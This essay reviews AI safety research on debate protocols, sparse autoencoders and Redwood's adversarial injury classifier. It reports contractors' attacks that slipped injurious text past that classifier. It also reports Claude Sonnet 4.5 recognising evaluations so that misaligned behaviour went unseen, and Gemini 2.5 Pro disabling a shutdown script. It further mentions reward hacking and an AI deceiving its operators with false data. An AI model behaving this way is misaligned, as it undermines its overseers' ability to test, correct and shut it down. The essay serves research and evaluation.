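
Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer required the second debater to find the flaw. The debate works roughly as follows:

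1. Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability for the answer.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn. She gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
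5. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability was from the truth.

The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still comes out ahead.

In a simplified version of the dishonest 100-step argument, all the steps appear in a single round. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step and says Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

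Suppose instead that Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true, but Bob makes the same estimates. She gains 0.01 whichever step she picks. Her honesty is therefore rewarded, but only slightly, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. Alice does much better when her argument rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. To deny the claim, Bob must say that at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so his probability for at least one study must be wrong by about 0.25. Alice can pick that study and gain about that much.

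Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this difference as stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For the 100-step argument it is 100. In a debate of depth *d*, an honest Alice who has a stable argument, and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, can expect to score at least

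1/ρ^(d+1)

Against any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who can hold her average score to at most

P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Dishonesty therefore doesn't pay on average even if Alice's argument is unstable. But an honest Alice may also lose if she has no stable argument, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. Stability is a condition for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

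The human's final judgement also has to be reliable, and Bob needs roughly the same knowledge as Alice. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to spread 100 steps over many small rounds.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every stage, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find a good Bob some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

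The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and this account follows their July 2026 revision.

### Disagreement over whether this is a solution

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in the post *Prover-Estimator Debate*. They described it as robust to obfuscated arguments but said they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes commented on the post that the technical work had impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break reasoning into parts. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected a change in the next version. Irving replied "I agree with this!" and went on to discuss experiments, but the 2026 revision kept the title.

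Jacob Pfau, who did not co-write the paper, asked Barnes why she didn't see it as a bigger advance. He suggested that it should be a significant update for most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original report. She said she had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

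The mathematics is largely undisputed. Under the new protocol, a dishonest debater can't expect to gain from an obfuscated argument. This is real progress, because she could in earlier recursive debates. But someone with a correct 100-step argument still has no efficient way to get it accepted. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a method that would reward any correct answer the system could efficiently find, and by that standard Barnes is right that the problem remains.

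Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments turned out to be rare in practice, or if someone found a protocol for detecting when the debaters understand a subject well enough to find any flaw in an argument. She also suggested that her experiments might have been partly a false negative, because the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

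### From a counterexample to a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice is lying, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another lie, so after *d* rounds Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

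In a three-round debate where every claim depends on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in 64, even though the full argument has 970,299 end points. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it, one question at a time. In the 100-step example, being right at least 90% of the time about both honest and dishonest arguments requires checking at least 80 steps. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that they couldn't see a way to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Li and colleagues showed that, under their assumption about human judgement, any way of doing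 so requires many checks, which turned the counterexample into an infeasibility result. Their protocol randomly checks arguments that can survive some mistakes, which is close to what Barnes and Christiano thought would remain possible.

The assumption about human judgement may be too strict, because a debater who understands physics may know where an argument is likely to be wrong without asking a human about each step. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could relax the assumption, perhaps by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, so Barnes's second hope has not been ruled out.

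### What experiments have tested

Researchers have continued to test debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, but its effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the benefit stated in its title. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The paper leaves for future work tasks that can't be checked automatically, where scalable oversight would matter most, and debaters who exploit weaknesses in the judge.

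These results are encouraging for debate, but an average improvement in accuracy doesn't show that honest debaters can defeat obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may not have learned to build them, or the questions may be too easy to need long arguments. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving said experiments since the original report had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and he hoped to build datasets that would test for it. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to aim for very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. That standard makes sense because a method that usually helps may still fail whenever somebody deliberately exploits its weakness.

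### An end to the work or a target for it

The 2020 result redirected some research effort. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had been thinking about approaches such as "learning the prior", which aims to help people trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer through debate. There is less evidence that the result ended whole agendas. One reader later asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason that interest in iterated amplification had apparently declined, but the question doesn't establish the cause or the decline itself. Work on debate continued, and in 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, with government funding.

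The obfuscated arguments result most clearly influenced what debate researchers tried to prove. The 2024 analysis and the 2025 and 2026 protocols all present obfuscated arguments as an obstacle that debate must overcome. Barnes and Christiano showed that the problem arose in practice and described exactly which honest and dishonest arguments were hard to tell apart. They deserve only part of the credit, since Irving had already seen the general problem and anyone could see that real debaters have limited computing power.

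A negative result of this kind adds an option to the earlier example of 100 researcher-years, where a field that learned Agenda A was infeasible could only move to a fallback worth 200. Suppose the result also shows researchers what they would have to change, and a revised version of A has a 0.3 chance of yielding 8 units per researcher-year. Working on the revision is then worth 240, so the negative result is worth 240 instead of 200. If the chance were only 0.2, the revision would be worth 160 and the field should still move to the fallback.

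A precise statement of the problem also makes it easier to tell whether a repair has worked. Researchers could test the idea of hidden solutions on the factoring example, where it succeeded, and then look for a similar problem where it failed. When the 2025 protocol appeared, Barnes could compare it with the examples she had published five years earlier and say which part of the problem remained.

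## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The case against sparse autoencoders comes from experiments. Several groups tried them on practical tasks and reported publicly that simpler methods usually did as well or better. No theorem or counterexample shows that sparse autoencoders cannot work.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers contain the information the model uses, but a single number rarely matches anything a person would recognise, because the model represents each concept with many numbers that it also uses for other concepts.

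An SAE rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here *x* is the original list, *h* is the longer one, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from *h*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity in *h*, which pushes the SAE to use only a few entries for each token. λ sets the balance between them.

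Each entry of *h* is a latent. Nobody decides in advance what a latent will stand for, so researchers try to work it out afterwards from the texts that activate it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes one latent, out of about 131,000 in the same SAE, that is active on the phrase "living room".

A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that don't, then fits one weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. Training a probe takes little compute, but the probe finds only the property that somebody has labelled.

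In 2023, two groups, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues, reported that people could interpret many SAE latents, and much research followed. The most ambitious hope was that the latents were the model's own concepts. If so, a researcher could see what a model was representing at any moment, including things nobody had thought to look for, such as a plan to deceive its users.

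Researchers found it hard to tell whether an SAE's latents matched the model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. Most instead measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations for a given number of active latents. New designs kept improving this accuracy, but nobody knew how much was enough, or what people could do with an SAE that reached that level.

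### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with an easier one. They therefore compared SAEs with linear probes at recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful.

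The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it can easily learn an accidental feature of its training examples that later prompts lack. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the most relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and so keep working when the prompts change.

The training data had 4,046 examples, with another 1,014 for validation. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from different collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making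 prompts harmless that the probes had not been trained on.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. The team evaluated each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Probe | On familiar kinds of prompt | On new kinds of prompt |
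|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| A single SAE latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though the best latent sometimes came close |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |

The gap in the last row was fairly small, but the team had predicted the opposite. They wondered whether the SAEs did worse because they had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

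Another experiment suggested that some of the loss arose because the SAE discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent. The team trained a linear probe on *x̂*, the activations reconstructed by the SAE. This probe did almost as well as one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, but scored 0.048 lower on new ones (0.039 after the extra training).

SAEs could have passed the test without beating the linear probe, because the team had said beforehand that coming close by a clearly different method would also count as encouraging. But the probe scored 0.999, so the test could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs, and a harder task might have been fairer.

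### Why the sparse probes might have done worse

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Or it may be such a combination, but current SAEs learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them. The accidental features of the training data may also have their own latents, so a sparse probe could pick them up as easily as the relevant concepts.

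Better SAEs might fix the problem if it comes from poor training or missing concepts, but it is much deeper if the things people care about don't correspond to a few latents even in a perfect SAE. The team guessed that several of these causes were at work, and wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones. So the experiment showed that these SAEs failed at this task, but left open whether SAEs could ever do it.

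The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before running the comparison.

That clean-up makes the main result harder to interpret, because it also improved the data used to train the linear probe. Without the clean-up, the probe might have learned the same accidental features and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they could probably have found the problems another way, since Kantamneni and colleagues had done so with simpler methods.

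### More than a hundred datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues, a group that included two members of the DeepMind team, tested SAE probes far more broadly, on 113 datasets they had collected. Each dataset paired pieces of text with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The group ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with SAEs from a different source.

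Researchers can easily make a new method look good by trying many versions and reporting the best. To avoid this, the researchers took five standard methods, picked whichever did best on validation data, and measured its performance on test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test results. They called this procedure a "quiver of arrows", with the SAE probe as a new arrow.

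With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because the method that does best on validation data is sometimes worse than another on test data.

The researchers had expected this, since an SAE loses some information and a linear probe with enough examples needs no help. They thought SAEs would be more useful under difficult conditions, so they tried four:

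- They cut the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They made one of the two answers rare, down to 5% of examples.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, in eight datasets.

On average, SAE probes did not help under any of these conditions. In the last condition, for example, the "living room" latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

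They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over that period, with little or no measurable improvement on this task.

### Gains that disappeared

The study is most instructive where the researchers describe their own early successes. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had at first used only the last token. When they switched to the whole prompt on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes looked much better.

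But the SAE probe could now use the whole prompt, while the baselines had only the last token. So the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average over them, which removed more than half of the apparent gain.

| What the researchers compared | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe did best |
|---|---|
| SAE probe and baselines, both using the last token | 2.2% |
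| SAE probe using the whole prompt, baselines using the last token | 19.6% |
| Both sides able to use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

The researchers also used latents to find faults in datasets, but they later found that ordinary probes could expose the same faults. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the latent was often right. Three language models voting together judged that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In another dataset, which mixed human and AI writing, a latent revealed that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. To find these faults with a probe, the researchers only had to look at what it had marked as ungrammatical, or run it over a large body of other text and see what it responded to.

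SAEs kept one advantage, on sentences mislabelled in the grammar dataset. The single latent classified these considerably more accurately than the ordinary probe did, probably because a classifier that depends on one latent has little capacity to learn labelling errors. But when the researchers deliberately corrupted labels across all the datasets, SAE probes had no advantage on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues described their study as one rigorous data point rather than a verdict on SAEs. They accepted that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage. They also accepted that more work on the SAE probes might have helped, but replied that the baselines deserve the same effort. Another group had reported success with SAE probes on safety-related data, but compared them only with probes that used a single token.

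### How weak results add up

Smith and colleagues called their own findings disheartening but not enough to make them stop prioritising basic SAE research. They did so because other groups had found similar results. Besides the 113-dataset study, Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs worse than baselines at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Wu and colleagues had reported poor results for steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

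Suppose, for example, that somebody gives a 50% chance to the claim that SAEs are a major advance. Even a major advance won't suit every task, so suppose it would lose to a good baseline half the time, while a minor tool would lose 90% of the time. Each loss is then 1.8 times as likely if SAEs are a minor tool. One loss lowers the probability of a major advance from 50% to 36%, a second to 24% and a third to 15%. If people should move to other work once the probability falls below 20%, as in the earlier example of 100 researcher-years, they should move only after the third loss.

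This assumes that the failures were independent, but they weren't. The DeepMind test and most of the 113-dataset study used the same family of SAEs on versions of the same model. Two researchers worked on both, and another member of the DeepMind team had worked on the forgetting study. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some shared flaw in today's SAEs would make them lose at every task, and the overall chance of each loss is the same as before. Three losses then leave the probability at about 30%, which is not low enough to justify leaving. The repetition on Llama matters because a fault in one family of SAEs wouldn't explain it.

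The calculation also has to include successes. On the same assumptions, one clear win is five times as likely if SAEs are a major advance as if they aren't, so it offsets nearly three losses. Smith and colleagues knew of a few successes, including one in which SAEs were better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, patterns used for searching text. They gave it little weight because the setting was narrow and the concept unusually simple. Somebody who counted it as a full success would still put the chance that SAEs are a major advance at about 46% after three independent losses, so much of the disagreement is about which successes are clear enough to count.

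The team's best argument was about the overall pattern, since any single loss could be dismissed as a poor choice of task. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. The shortage of successes is stronger evidence because researchers are usually quicker to publish a success than a failure.

The team argued that the field's heavy investment in SAEs had made sense mainly because SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, and that this now looked unlikely. They speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested, meaning that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everybody should stop working on them.

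### A failure of the tool or of the field

Some interpretability researchers thought the results had wider implications. A linear probe used only as a classifier is hardly an interpretability method, because nobody tries to understand what it has found. So when a probe outperforms an SAE, the result counts against SAEs, but it is also evidence that people can do the task without understanding the model at all. If simple baselines keep outperforming SAEs, interpretability of any kind is worth the effort for fewer tasks.

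The same critics doubted that the experiments had tested SAEs in particular. The failed prediction was that a classifier will generalise better if it relies on a few meaningful concepts, and this might be false even with an SAE that found every concept in a model perfectly. On that view, the experiments are evidence against an idea about interpretability in general, and weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts.

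A reasonable answer to this objection is that an SAE that cannot isolate harmful intent in a few latents is less useful than people had hoped, whether the cause is bad training or a mismatch between the model's concepts and ours. People want to detect harmful intent, and the linear probe showed that the information was in the activations. But the critics are right that this answer doesn't tell us which cause is responsible.

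If only SAEs have disappointed, researchers would naturally turn to another interpretability method. But if good baselines have lowered the value of the whole field, many of those other methods are less attractive too, and some researchers should consider leaving the field. Researchers who wanted SAEs for discovering things nobody had labelled have less reason to switch methods or leave, because probes cannot compete with SAEs at that task.

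### The pragmatic turn

In the months that followed, the DeepMind team moved closer to the wider reading. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had given up hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models by the time Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had turned from that goal to problems whose solution might directly help make advanced AI safe. Nanda made the same argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

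The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and which should track progress towards a more distant goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. When asked, the team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for reverse-engineering networks.

SAEs are the main case study in the announcement. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, and thought it would have progressed much faster by testing them on proxy tasks instead of trying to improve reconstruction. It felt that, in the first six months after the Anthropic paper of October 2023, it had learned little about whether SAEs would deliver what people hoped. The DeepMind test appeared 17 months after that paper. The same experiments would have been more useful a year earlier, when more of the work still lay ahead.

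In a newer example, Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but this was because it had become good at recognising tests. To make the model less aware that it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although the DeepMind team said that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier.

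Another example fits the argument that baselines lower the value of interpretability in general. The team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

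The negative results on SAEs were only part of the case for the change. Google DeepMind also pointed out that newer models behave in ways worth studying directly, and said its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to work. It still recommended SAEs for discovering unexpected things, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It also said that, as an exception to its findings, SAEs seem better for building classifiers that detect personal information, though not when all the text is in English.

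### Defences of ambition

Critics of the change in direction mostly did not dispute the experiments. One reader commented that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and that asking every project for a path to impact steers people away from important discoveries. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection. It accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but thought too many researchers already preferred it.

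On 5 December 2025, an OpenAI researcher published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends trying to understand neural networks completely. It compares present methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. It also argues that methods that happen to work on today's models may fail on very different future models, and that only someone who knows why the methods work is likely to foresee this.

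The main evidence in the defence comes from work that doesn't use SAEs. The author's group trained new models whose parts have few connections, which makes the mechanism behind a behaviour easier to trace. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain a behaviour of similar complexity. This shows that researchers can give up on SAEs without giving up on full understanding. It is weaker evidence that anyone can fully understand the large models companies use, because the new models were small and built to be understandable.

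A reader replied that the goal is impossible because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader asked how the defenders' approach would differ from the pragmatic one if they settled for partial understanding. Another reader thought the two would differ because developers who use an interpretability signal to change a model risk training it to hide what the signal detects, and a deeper understanding might hold up better against this.

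*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the use of baselines. It argues that interpretability takes more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, so researchers who keep only what does better on a practical task will select for performance rather than understanding. The warning about relying on one kind of test is fair, but SAE research before 2025 had the opposite problem. It relied on its own measure, with very little evidence that improving it helped anyone understand anything.

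*What just happened?*, a 2026 post, discusses a different kind of pragmatism. Its author, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers at the leading AI companies justified work that made AI more capable by claiming it would help safety. The post also warns that people who choose projects by their likely impact can easily find reasons for whatever they already wanted to do, a general warning relevant to the DeepMind team's method. It praises Anthropic's early interpretability research, especially the work before SAEs.

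### Results since the turn

Research in 2026 has strengthened some of the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that restricted the latents' directions or activity to random values. If training finds a model's real concepts, the random versions should do much worse.

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
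|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results could mean that SAEs learn little, or that the usual measures cannot distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew only the second conclusion, which also weakens much of the earlier evidence for SAEs. By May 2026, another paper had raised the same doubt in its title, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

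Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested whether the more interpretable ones were better for steering. They were, but only slightly. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then chose latents by measuring how much each one changes the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering scores by 52.52% over the best previous way of choosing latents, which suggests that some earlier failures came from using the wrong latents. That comparison did not include a method that needs no SAE. Among latents chosen with the new method, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

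*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can also fail when concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose the training examples combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but the test combines 1 with 3. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a linear probe can do well in training and fail badly on the new pair. SAEs fail as well, but the paper proposes improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them. If this is right, the probe's nearly perfect result in the DeepMind test is a poor guide to how probes will do on unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

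### Whether people moved

The clearest change was in the DeepMind team itself, which said in March 2025 that it would study other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Even this change was partial, since in December, the same month as the pragmatic announcement, the developers of the team's public SAE collection announced a successor, Gemma Scope 2.

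There is little evidence of how far the rest of the field followed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability that year. But a single year's estimate doesn't show how many of them came from SAE research, and some of the people the review lists were already doing this kind of work. Measuring the effect of the negative results would require yearly counts of people or papers on SAEs from before and after March 2025, and a way to separate that effect from other influences, such as the arrival of models that reason in writing.

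Researchers were still publishing on how to train SAEs in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) appeared. Some of the continuing SAE research studies the limits of SAEs and looks for better ways to evaluate them, as Smith and colleagues had asked. A count of SAE papers would therefore understate the effect of the negative results, because a researcher who switched from improving reconstruction to testing whether latents mean anything would still be counted as working on SAEs.

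## The Redwood injury classifier

In May 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, announced encouraging results from its first big project. Four months later, the team wrote that it had overstated those results.

A system that is right 99.9% of the time is good enough for most purposes, but not if one of the remaining errors could be a disaster. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure while a system is in use. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one in training, but that checking every output afterwards would be too slow or expensive. This sets aside the problem that debate tries to solve, where people can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

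Redwood used adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which a model fails badly, train the model on them, and then search again. Paul Christiano proposed the project. Redwood hoped to continue until nobody could find a failure.

### A filter for fan fiction

The team used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or worsened an existing one. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. If the classifier rejected the sentence, the language model generated another.

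The final classifier accepted a sentence only if it estimated the chance of an injury at below about 0.18%. This strict threshold meant that it also rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters noticed almost no loss of quality in what remained.

The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 examples, about 10% of them injurious. The team then attacked it in three ways and added the results to the training data:

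1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these to make another 12,514.
3. Contractors used a software tool to rewrite existing injurious passages, which gave 4,904 more.

The tool highlighted the words that seemed to affect the classifier's score most. When a contractor clicked on a word, she saw a list of plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the injury score most. One attack started from a passage in which somebody expects to search through a hundred bodies. Twenty-three minutes of swapping words and adding clauses lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.002, just low enough to get past the version of the classifier under attack.

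### What the training changed

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to fool the classifier. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes per successful attack on the original version and 26 minutes on the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the language model's sentences described an injury. The team estimated that this fell to 0.003% with the original classifier and 0.002% with the final one, but the margins of error were much larger than the difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary training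 and the strict threshold.

The test was too small to rule out a real benefit. If adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen only from two to one. A test set ten times as large would have given about 20 misses against 10, but labelling it would have cost more than $300,000 at Redwood's estimate of about $10,000 per 30,000 examples. The final classifier's two misses were borderline. In one, a character says only that somebody "didn't look so good" the last time they met.

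### What Redwood took back

On 17 September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a follow-up on behalf of the team, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username (dmz, 2022).

| | Announcement, May 2022 | Follow-up, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | Adversarial training did no harm | Adversarial training did not reduce the failure rate |
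| Deliberate attacks | The classifier became significantly harder to fool | Much of the gain may come from recognising the style of these particular attacks |
| Worst failures | The aim was to train until these were no longer very bad | Very bad failures remained |
| Overall | Progress towards techniques that might make it much less likely that an AI system behaves well only until it is in use | Much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped for |

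The follow-up did not withdraw any of the main measurements, but the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It added a note to the top of the announcement saying that the tone had been "overly positive".

The follow-up also reported that, after the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, used the rewriting tool to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10% and let it through. Finding this example took around 40 minutes. Most of the contractors' examples had only hinted at an injury, so the 26-minute average was a poor measure of how hard it was to get something this blatant past the classifier.

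The other finding was that the classifier had not really learned from the attacks. It gave more than 99% of the rewrites held out of its training data no more than a 50% probability of being injurious, although human labellers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. It could still reject many of them, because the threshold for rejection was a probability of only 0.2%. Training had apparently raised its scores for this kind of text slightly without teaching it to identify the injuries.

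Part of the problem was visible to careful readers in May. One replied to the announcement that doubling an attacker's effort was a small gain, and that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Ziegler said he had also hoped for more, but thought the team had made real progress.

### Approach, task or execution

Ziegler mostly blamed how the team had carried out the project. The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had no blatant failures to learn from. The team had also retrained it only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones. The classifier was also small, with about 300 million parameters, so it may not have been able to learn much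 from some 6,000 examples.

Ziegler also blamed the task. A classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story, even if it was "trying its best". A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood worries most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and showing its operators false data. Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the language model itself to avoid them. A model too weak to write such descriptions would then almost never fail, and a model that could write them should be able to learn to avoid them.

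He called adversarial training one of the most promising routes to solving the problem. He wrote that the team had not demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in training could explain what happened. The results showed that robustness doesn't come easily to a team that makes many mistakes, but they gave little evidence of what a better project could achieve on a more suitable task.

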